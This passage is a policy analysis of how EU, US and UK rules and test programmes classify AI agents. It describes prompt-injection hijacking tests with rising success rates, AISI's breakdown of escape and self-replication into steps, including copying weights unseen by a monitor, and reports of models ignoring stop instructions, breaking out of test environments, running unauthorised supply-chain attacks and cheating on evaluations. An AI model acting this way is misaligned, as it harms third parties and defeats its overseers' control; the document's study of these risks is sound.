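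Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could attack computer networks. In tests, the model finds and exploits weaknesses over many steps, which is a capability. It sometimes continues after an instruction to stop, which is a propensity. The developer plans to sell the model as an agent with two affordances, an open internet connection and the ability to run commands without human approval. Together, these make the product much more dangerous than any one of them would alone. The developer could address the propensity by retraining the model to obey instructions to stop, or limit the affordances by requiring approval before it runs a command.

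The developer combines this information with scenarios of how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with risk tiers that it has defined in advance, largely in terms of capabilities. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the release or cancel it. The Code sorts risks by kind, and the developer then grades each one using its own tiers.

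Much of this applies directly to agents. The help desk's list of relevant provisions includes those on autonomy, planning, tool access, human oversight and interaction with other AI systems. Another provision requires developers to test a model under conditions that match its expected use, including access to similar tools. A developer that plans to sell a coding agent therefore can't rely on tests of the model as a plain chatbot.

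The Code also covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on one of the Code's commitments, divides the work into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must assign all four and give the people in charge of them enough staff, money, information and computing power.

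Following the Code does not prove that a developer has complied with the Act. According to the European Parliament briefing, only harmonised standards (technical standards the EU has formally recognised) create a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

### The amended timetable and who supervises agents

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, set the current dates when it amended the Act in July. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties mainly because the standards that explain how to meet them were late and the national bodies needed to check compliance were also behind schedule. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, the one on quality management.

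| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
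| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A provider could therefore launch a recruitment agent in November 2027 and avoid the duties until its design changes significantly. Keeping an agent's design stable could be hard, because providers often replace the underlying model or add tools. The regulation doesn't specify whether such an update counts as a significant change.

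For the next year, the EU's main powers over the most capable agents come from its rules for models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

The Omnibus also connects the supervision of models and systems. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, is now solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If a model developer sells its own office agent, the AI Office supervises both. If the online shop builds an agent on another company's model, a national authority usually supervises the agent while the AI Office supervises the model. There are exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure, law enforcement and regulated products.

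The Act now mentions "Agentic AI" in an annex of codes that show which types of AI an independent assessment body is competent to check. One code covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". The code gives providers no duties and doesn't affect a system's risk class. It also overlaps with another code, because most current agents run on general-purpose models, and systems built on those models already have their own code.

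### The case for sorting by purpose, and the problem of general agents

The main argument for the EU's approach is that AI's effect on people's rights depends on how it is used. The same model can keep someone from getting a job when it ranks applicants, but harm no one when it ranks holiday photos. If the Act imposed the same duties on both uses, it would burden the photo service without making job applicants any safer. The European Commission's draft similarly describes the closed list of uses as a way to target the rules and spare most systems unnecessary costs.

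Supporters also argue that a law without technical categories doesn't become outdated. Nannini and colleagues say lawmakers deliberately left "agent" undefined because they would have had to update the definition as designs changed. The law's definition of an AI system mentions varying levels of autonomy, possible adaptation after deployment, and outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Agents meet all these conditions, although lawmakers settled the text before agents were widely used.

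But the Act's history only partly supports this argument, because sorting systems by use alone had not been enough. The European Parliament briefing notes that the Commission's 2021 proposal set out levels of risk for systems, and that the Council and Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. The 10²⁵ threshold is also tied to a particular way of building AI and could become outdated if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power.

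A provider also can't tell from a broad definition how to comply. Nannini and colleagues cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded that the planned technical standards would probably not fully address the risks of agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. The Act covers such an agent, but its provider cannot lawfully sell it once the high-risk duties apply.

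The most serious objection is that a general agent has no fixed purpose. An office assistant might book a flight, correct a spreadsheet and shortlist job applicants in a single day. The provider has to classify the system before selling it, but the user chooses the tasks afterwards. Nannini and colleagues report that legal scholars have similarly criticised the Act for assuming that products, risks and companies' roles stay fixed.

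The Commission replies that if the provider markets the assistant for almost anything, the assistant's purpose includes high-risk uses, so the provider must meet the high-risk duties. If the provider clearly and consistently excludes recruitment, a company that repurposes the assistant for recruitment may legally become the provider and take on those duties.

This is a reasonable way to decide who is responsible, but it doesn't ensure that the responsible company can do the work. A small firm that used an office assistant to shortlist applicants might have to document a system it didn't build. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help with documentation, technical access and information about known failures, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exclusion leaves the small firm with less help. The European Commission describes its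 thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security.

The Act's newest ban, on AI systems intended to produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, offers another way to deal with systems that have many uses. It also covers general image generators if their capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A similar test for agents would depend on whether an assistant will shortlist applicants when told to, and on what the provider has done to prevent this. The provider would then have to block the task or meet the high-risk duties, and prohibiting the task in its terms of service would not be enough. The comparison has limits because shortlisting applicants is lawful, and some providers would probably block it just to avoid the cost of compliance.

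## The United States: security standards, state laws and voluntary commitments

Three kinds of US sources bear on how agents are classified. The first is voluntary federal guidance, which for agents is mostly about security. The second is state law, under which California and New York regulate the developers of the largest models. The third is a set of commitments that six companies made to the White House in September 2026.

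### Federal guidance on risks and attacks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework arranges its 72 items under four functions. An organisation assigns responsibility for AI (govern), works out what a system is for and what could go wrong (map), tests it (measure) and acts on the results (manage). These steps are the same for a spam filter and an agent, so the framework covers the online shop's refund agent. However, the shop has to identify the agent's specific risks itself.

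In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI with a list of twelve risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- confabulation, NIST's word for hallucination;
- dangerous, violent or hateful content;
- data privacy;
- environmental impacts;
- harmful bias and homogenisation;
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying too much on a system;
- information integrity, such as disinformation;
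- information security;
- intellectual property;
- obscene, degrading or abusive content;
- value chain and component integration, which concerns parts bought from others.

Most of these concern what a model writes or draws, and none is specific to agents. A refund sent to a fraudster isn't harmful content, so the shop would have to treat it as an information security problem. NIST wrote the list under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have since written a profile for agents.

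NIST's third text, *AI 100-2*, is a taxonomy of attacks on AI, last revised in 2025. It sorts attacks on generative systems largely by the attacker's goal, which may be to make the system unavailable, corrupt its behaviour, extract private data or get around its restrictions on misuse. If a fraudster hides an instruction in a complaint to trigger a refund, that is an attack on the agent's behaviour, but if the instruction makes the agent reveal other customers' addresses, it is an attack on privacy. The taxonomy doesn't cover an agent that refunds everyone because its manager asked for fewer complaints, which TC260's framework classes as a planning failure, because no attacker is involved.

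NIST published tests of agents in January 2025 and began a broader initiative on standards for them in early 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative has three parts: help for industry in developing standards for agents, support for open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST also asked for comments on how to secure agents and on a concept paper about their identity, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Pillsbury advises institutions to take part early, before the standards influence government purchasing and supervision. That influence could give a voluntary standard force without a new law.

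### How the hijacking tests work

The most concrete federal work on agents comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and much of it concerns hijacking. Agents can be hijacked because a language model usually receives its developer's trusted instructions and outside data as one combined input. An attacker can put commands in an email, a file or a website, and an agent that reads them may carry them out.

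CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests with AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings from researchers at ETH Zurich. The four settings are office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, and each has tools the agent can use. In every scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent then encounters data containing a malicious one. CAISI counts the agent as hijacked if it completes the malicious task.

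The agent in these tests used an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which AgentDojo had found to be one of the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, so that an attack couldn't succeed just by fitting the examples it came from. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker wouldn't need to know much about the workplace. The 11% figure reflected the model's resistance to familiar attacks more than its security.

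CAISI also added more serious malicious tasks, in which the agent was told to download and run an unknown program, send all of its user's cloud files to a stranger, or email a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently complied with each kind of task.

The most useful result for classification comes from five malicious tasks with an average success rate of 57%. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Running a malicious program succeeded often and was seriously dangerous, while stealing files succeeded much less often but would do great damage. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately. Grading agents by the average would give the same grade to an agent that sends stray emails and one that runs an attacker's software.

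Repetition matters too, because a model may respond differently to the same attack each time. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If attempts are independent, an attack that works 5% of the time has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate across the five tasks rose from 57% to 80%. It would have risen to almost 100% if every attack had an independent 57% chance on each attempt, so some attacks must have kept failing. The rate for repeated attempts is more realistic for an agent that reads thousands of emails from strangers.

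The model in these tests is now old, but a later competition had similar results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. The number of successes differed sharply between models and was not consistently related to their general ability, so grading agents by capability alone would not reliably show how easy they are to hijack. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models also tended to work on the less resistant ones, but not the reverse.

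CAISI measures these weaknesses but does not set a passing score. Hijacking counts as an operative failure mode in federal guidance because a test for it exists, but no company has to run the test or act on the result.

### Agents that fail without an attacker

Several outside groups have urged the government to look beyond hijacking. America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* separates three problems: poisoning a model during training, hijacking an agent in use, and misbehaviour that arises because developers can't guarantee how a model will act. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to NIST's request for comments, explains that the third problem is new because ordinary software follows instructions written in advance, whereas an agent interprets its inputs and chooses its own actions. An organisation therefore has to trust the agent's judgement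 as well as its execution. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend), told NIST that agents could pose novel threats leading to loss of control, and asked for faster progress on measuring this.

An office can reduce hijacking by filtering incoming emails or stopping the agent from reading messages from strangers, but neither measure helps if the agent deletes a folder because it has misunderstood its user. Limiting permissions helps in both cases, since an agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whether it has been hijacked or has made a mistake. NIST's work on identity could therefore help against misbehaviour even if it was meant to stop attackers.

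### State laws on the largest models

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their scope by the size of the model and the developer, and then describe the disasters they are meant to prevent.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The model in the earlier worked example, which was just over the EU's threshold, would need more than eight times as much training compute to qualify. Large frontier developers, whose annual revenue including affiliates is above $500 million, have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, which include publishing a report when they release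 a model.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

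That last form comes closest to describing an agent, although the law has no category for agents. It depends on what the model does and how little anyone supervises it. The thresholds for harm are very high, and the loss from an agent emptying one family's bank account would fall far below them. If the same fault cost ten thousand shops $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but lawyers could argue about whether this was a single incident. TC260's grading, by contrast, directly accounts for scale of use.

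New York's legislature passed a somewhat different bill in June 2025. It set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and defined large developers by their spending on computing power for training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law. The amended RAISE Act uses the $500 million revenue threshold and a definition of catastrophic risk like that in SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California, or 24 hours there when lives are in imminent danger. Reportable incidents in California include some involving loss of control or a model that deceives its developer.

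Neither law gives the online shop any duties, because it hasn't trained a frontier model. The developer of the model inside the refund agent may have duties under both, but these concern catastrophes, not mistaken refunds. A recruitment agent that wrongly rejects applicants is also outside both laws, although the EU classifies such agents as high-risk. Other laws, such as those against discrimination in hiring, still apply.

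### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders or representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence in general, not for a special class of very advanced systems.

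The two-page document sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
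4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

This divides responsibilities within a company more than it classifies risks, much as the EU Code of Practice does in its commitment on risk responsibility. But under one clause that bears directly on agents, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this clause to recent incidents, including four in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. A test for hijacking would not check for this kind of behaviour because it starts with an attacker's instruction, whereas the Accord covers the behaviour whether or not an attacker is involved.

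How much the clause requires will depend on standards that do not exist yet. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until then, auditors have no common standard for judging those controls. One company could forbid its agents to open any connection outside a test, while another could just review their logs afterwards.

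The Accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Any moral obligation applies only to the signatories, not to start-ups that build agents on their models.

A separate federal scheme is harder to assess. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish the document, which supports an executive order of 2 June. State regulators and companies that buy agents cannot use the framework's categories if those categories are secret,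 though secrecy may make sense for details of dangerous tests.

### Bills in Congress and a proposed hazard scale

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would turn parts of this arrangement into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), a Transformer article, compares three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. An older proposal, the AI Risk Evaluation Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

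| Proposal | Form | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill, 2025 | Federal evaluation of models above 10²⁶ operations, with a fine of $1 million a day for deploying one without it |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026, since revised | Published risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal by Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
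| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Policy proposal, November 2026 | Federal hazard levels, each with its own safeguards |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act is closest to the state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has published a guide to it. According to the guide, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the bill identifies developers by computing power, revenue and spending, and an official could raise these thresholds by rule. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk and their decisions about using models internally. Those decisions are important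 for agents because a company's own staff may give an unreleased model access to valuable systems. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July version, adds that developers would have 72 hours to report incidents and that a public register would list the large ones. Transformer notes that the revised version has no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act's liability provision comes closest to addressing agents' behaviour. It would make developers liable to third parties for a model's unintended actions, so a court would have to examine a particular action and its consequences. The other bills mainly define which models warrant attention. All of the bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

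The last proposal in the table, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, comes from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, whose press release of 17 November appears on Targeted News Service. Kelly wants NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents. The framework would also place federal examiners inside the leading AI companies, with full access to models and facilities, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. Military AI would have to pass independent tests before deployment, and companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face penalties.

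Kelly's scale would rank hazards by severity, whereas NIST's documents only sort them into categories. But the comparison with nuclear safety is imperfect. Inspectors can measure the type and quantity of radioactive material in a building, and the Energy Department can use that to estimate how far the harm would spread if the material escaped. AI has no equivalent quantity. Training computation can be measured, but it doesn't account for the tools a model is given later, which is also a weakness of the EU's threshold.

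Biosafety levels, Kelly's other example, may suit agents better. A laboratory's level depends on both the microbe and the work, so the same microbe can need stricter precautions when researchers grow it in large amounts. A similar scale for AI could give one model a low level as a chatbot and a higher level as an agent with access to a power station. The proposal refers throughout to the model's riskiness and does not say whether tools and permissions would count.

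### Whether the layers need to connect

One argument for the present arrangement is that technical guidance can change quickly. CAISI's staff improved AgentDojo in several days, and the rise in the attack success rate from 11% to 81% shows how misleading an outdated test can be. If Congress had written the original attacks into law, developers could have passed the test with agents that were easy to hijack. Companies also have a commercial reason to follow good standards. The America First Policy Institute quotes CAISI's view that security concerns about agents in government agencies "hinder adoption today", so a supplier that can show its agent is safe should find more buyers.

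The other part of the case is that existing laws already apply to what agents do. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, favours regulation sector by sector, as MeriTalk reported from the AI summit in New Delhi. Federal law forbids discrimination in hiring whether a manager or an agent rejects the applicant, and a shop that cheats its customers can't excuse itself by blaming software. A bank regulator is also likely to understand a payment agent better than a general AI regulator would. This argument is strong for familiar harms with an identifiable victim, but weaker when an agent breaks into a computer network during a test, since the developer may belong to no regulated sector and may not have intended the forbidden act.

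Critics object that these standards, laws and commitments don't form a coherent system. Suppose a software company runs a coding agent on a frontier model, and the agent enters a supplier's network and deletes the supplier's records. NIST's guidance may have covered how to limit the agent's access, but the company was free to ignore it. Damage of $5 million would be far below the thresholds in SB 53 and RAISE. The Accord may apply to the model's developer, but it gives the supplier no remedy. The supplier could sue under ordinary law, but the court would have to decide who was at fault without a shared classification of the agent, its permissions or the failure.

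SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they take national and international standards into account, so a framework that California enforces can include NIST guidance. A developer could cite CAISI's hijacking tests, for example. But the law doesn't specify which tests to use or what result is good enough, and companies that only deploy agents don't have to publish a framework.

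Support for a more unified approach crosses party lines. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* reports that a senator from each party asked the White House for a comprehensive plan. Supporters disagree about whether federal law should override state law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that it should, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. The advocacy groups in a September letter from ARI (2026) also want federal rules, but they want binding standards and mandatory independent audits as a minimum that states may exceed. Londono's single statute would give developers one set of categories. If Congress passed it without binding standards, it would also remove state laws, which are now the only rules with legal force specifically for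 frontier models.

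## The United Kingdom: measuring capabilities without a legal category

At the start of 2026, the UK had no AI-specific statute and no legal category for agents. Existing laws and non-statutory principles apply to AI based on how people use it, according to a January briefing from the House of Lords Library. The UK's classification of agents is spread across the work of sector regulators, the national risk register, the security services' assessments and the research programme of the AI Security Institute (AISI).

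### Regulators, the risk register and the security services

The 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators, so more than one could act on the same agent. If the online shop were British, the data protection regulator could investigate how its refund agent handled customers' addresses, and the consumer regulator could act if the agent misled customers about their rights. Automated vehicles are an exception because they have their own statute.

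Under 2024 guidance for UK regulators, people must be able to intervene in a system's operations "irrespective of a system's safety and level of autonomy", as the House of Lords Library notes. This principle applies equally to a simple chatbot and a highly autonomous agent, whereas TC260 in China grades systems partly by their intelligence.

The National Risk Register is the government's public list of emergencies that could seriously harm the country. In the 2023 edition, the government scored floods and pandemics but not AI, which it described as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that can make emergencies more likely or more severe. The 2025 edition covered only acute risks, and the government discussed AI in a separate analysis of chronic risks later that year. Agents had no entry of their own, so if an agent shut down a power station, the closest entry would be the one for a cyberattack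 on infrastructure. That entry describes the damage but not whether a person ordered it.

The security services differ on whether AI is itself a threat or a tool for attackers. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned of potential future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) mostly treats AI as a tool for attackers. Its report *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC has also reported that attackers are using agent software designed for authorised security tests, and that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new.

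### How the institute divides its work

AISI has the most detailed scheme. *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists six areas. AISI chose them because they could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and because governments have a role in addressing them.

| Research area | The risk | An example of what AISI studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | People use AI to attack computer systems | Whether a model can find and exploit software flaws |
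| Dual-use science | People misuse AI that is highly capable at science | Whether a model helps novices write workable laboratory protocols |
| Criminal misuse | People use AI to commit other crimes | Whether a model explains how to embezzle money undetected |
| Autonomous systems | Misuse escalates out of control, or a system does harm without meaningful human oversight | Whether a model can copy itself across the internet |
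| Societal resilience | Widespread use of AI disrupts the economy or society | Whether interacting agents could destabilise markets |
| Human influence | AI manipulates, persuades or deceives people | Whether a model can deceive players in a game |

These areas guide research rather than rank products. Recruitment agents, which the EU classes as high-risk, have no obvious place among them, because an unfair shortlist is serious for the applicant but doesn't threaten national security.

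AISI distinguishes misuse from a system acting on its own mainly by the questions it asks. For misuse, it asks what a person could do with the model's help. In one study, people without scientific training wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those using advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those using only the internet, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). For criminal misuse, AISI sends models many requests for help with crimes and grades each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal.

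For autonomous systems, AISI asks whether a model could get around the controls on it and whether it tends to try. In a September 2026 test of the second question, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The model invented identities and submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects. AISI has also disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

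The two kinds of risk overlap. AISI's definition of autonomous systems includes misuse that escalates out of control, and a model that can break into a network can do so whether a criminal instructs it or it strays from a legitimate task. AISI's organisation now reflects this overlap. *Expression of Interest- Cyber &amp; Autonomous Systems Team*, a job advertisement, describes a single team that tests cyber skills, autonomy and the ability to do AI research. Combining the capability tests makes sense, but the two risks still need different safeguards. Vetting customers can keep a hacking tool from criminals, but it doesn't stop an honest customer's agent from attacking someone unprompted.

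### How a risk becomes a test

A danger such as "an AI system escapes control" is too vague to measure, so AISI breaks it down. Researchers first map how control could fail, using methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In fault tree analysis, for example, an engineer starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The researchers then compare this map with the controls that AI companies have or are likely to adopt, and identify the abilities an AI system would need to defeat those controls.

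AISI then divides each of these abilities into smaller ones and draws the connections as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows that never loop back. To copy itself across the internet, for example, a model might have to obtain its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), rent a computer and start running there. AISI builds a test for each part, often with imitation websites and networks. Its self-replication benchmark has 50 tasks. In one, the model being tested must copy a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without another language model detecting it.

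These smaller abilities are precursors, and they can give an early warning because some appear before a model can do the whole task. But they don't add up in a simple way. If a task has five steps, and a model independently succeeds at each one 80% of the time, its chance of completing all five in one attempt is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

A model could therefore do well on every separate test and still usually fail the whole task. But an agent that notices its mistakes and retries could do much better than 33%.

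The results also depend on how AISI runs the tests. AISI found in 2026 that giving agents a larger computing budget changes their measured capability, and that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score may therefore be too low because the tester stopped too early, or too high because the model cheated. A law that used such a score as a threshold would also have to specify the computing budget and define cheating.

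### The December 2026 network test

AISI also tests whether models can carry out whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from its hardest range so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the model to find.

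*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account of the set-up. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. The network had separate groups of Windows accounts for corporate, management and research work. Its defences included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that automatically detects attacks on individual machines. Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login details for it. Its task was to take control of the research systems by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password.

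| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve runs is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. But how the models succeeded is also informative. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

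Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions would do.
- No security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the attack.
- A Windows feature that protects stored login details was off because it worked poorly in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
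- A misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first taking over the company's outward-facing machines.

Other conditions could make the test harder than some real attacks. The network was small and lacked cloud services, real users and neglected old systems, which can all give an attacker a way in. The models also had no internet access or human help. Thesis9 reports that AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

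AISI said its results support OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's highest level. OpenAI had already given the model this rating when it launched on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. One of OpenAI's criteria for the rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The router error weakens the evidence for "from start to finish" because it let the models skip an intended first stage, but they still had to find their own way through the rest of the network.

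The rating affects who can use the model and how. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber requests, and it offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it continues to monitor. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI supplies the measurement, while OpenAI sets the criteria, gives the rating and chooses the restrictions.

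### The case for measuring first

One argument for the British approach is that sensible categories require knowing what the systems can do. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The Zero Energy test took five months to build, and AISI expected it to remain difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. A test fixed in law that spring would have been outdated by the autumn, like the old hijacking attacks that CAISI replaced. AISI can change its tests without new legislation.

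The government also argues that regulators should focus on how people use AI. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet on the trends report, contrasts this with "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules". The advantage, as with the sector-by-sector approach Kratsios favours in the United States, is that regulators know their own fields. A medicines regulator, for example, already knows what evidence a medical device needs.

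A general office assistant is as hard to classify under the UK's approach as under the EU's rules, because its tasks may fall under several regulators. The approach also doesn't cover the model inside the agent. A financial regulator can order a bank to stop using an unsafe payment agent, but it can't easily make an American developer retrain the model.

### Abilities without duties

The main objection is that no one has to act when AISI finds a dangerous ability. If OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra one level lower and released it with weak safeguards, AISI could have published its disagreement but could not have blocked the release. Loss of control and self-replication are operative risk categories in the UK because AISI tests for them, but the tests impose no duty on developers. AISI also keeps some of its methods secret for security reasons, so outsiders can't fully check how it reached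 its results.

Existing law may not cover cases where an agent acts unprompted. The main offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to know that their access to a computer is unauthorised. A company's coding agent might break into a supplier's network by itself, without anyone at the company knowing. The offence fits that case less well than one where an attacker uses the agent as a tool.

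The House of Lords Library describes several proposals for binding rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, wants mandatory testing of general-purpose systems before release, duties to report to the authorities, and powers for regulators to intervene when a model poses serious risks. RAND Europe, which the government commissioned to study loss-of-control emergencies, recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a ban on developing superintelligent AI.

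The UK government replies that AISI's findings already help developers strengthen their safeguards and make release decisions. AISI found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get around one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. However, the comparison doesn't show how much of this improvement came from AISI's work, and AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested. Cooperation also gives AISI access to models before release, and companies might offer that access less freely to a body that could punish them.

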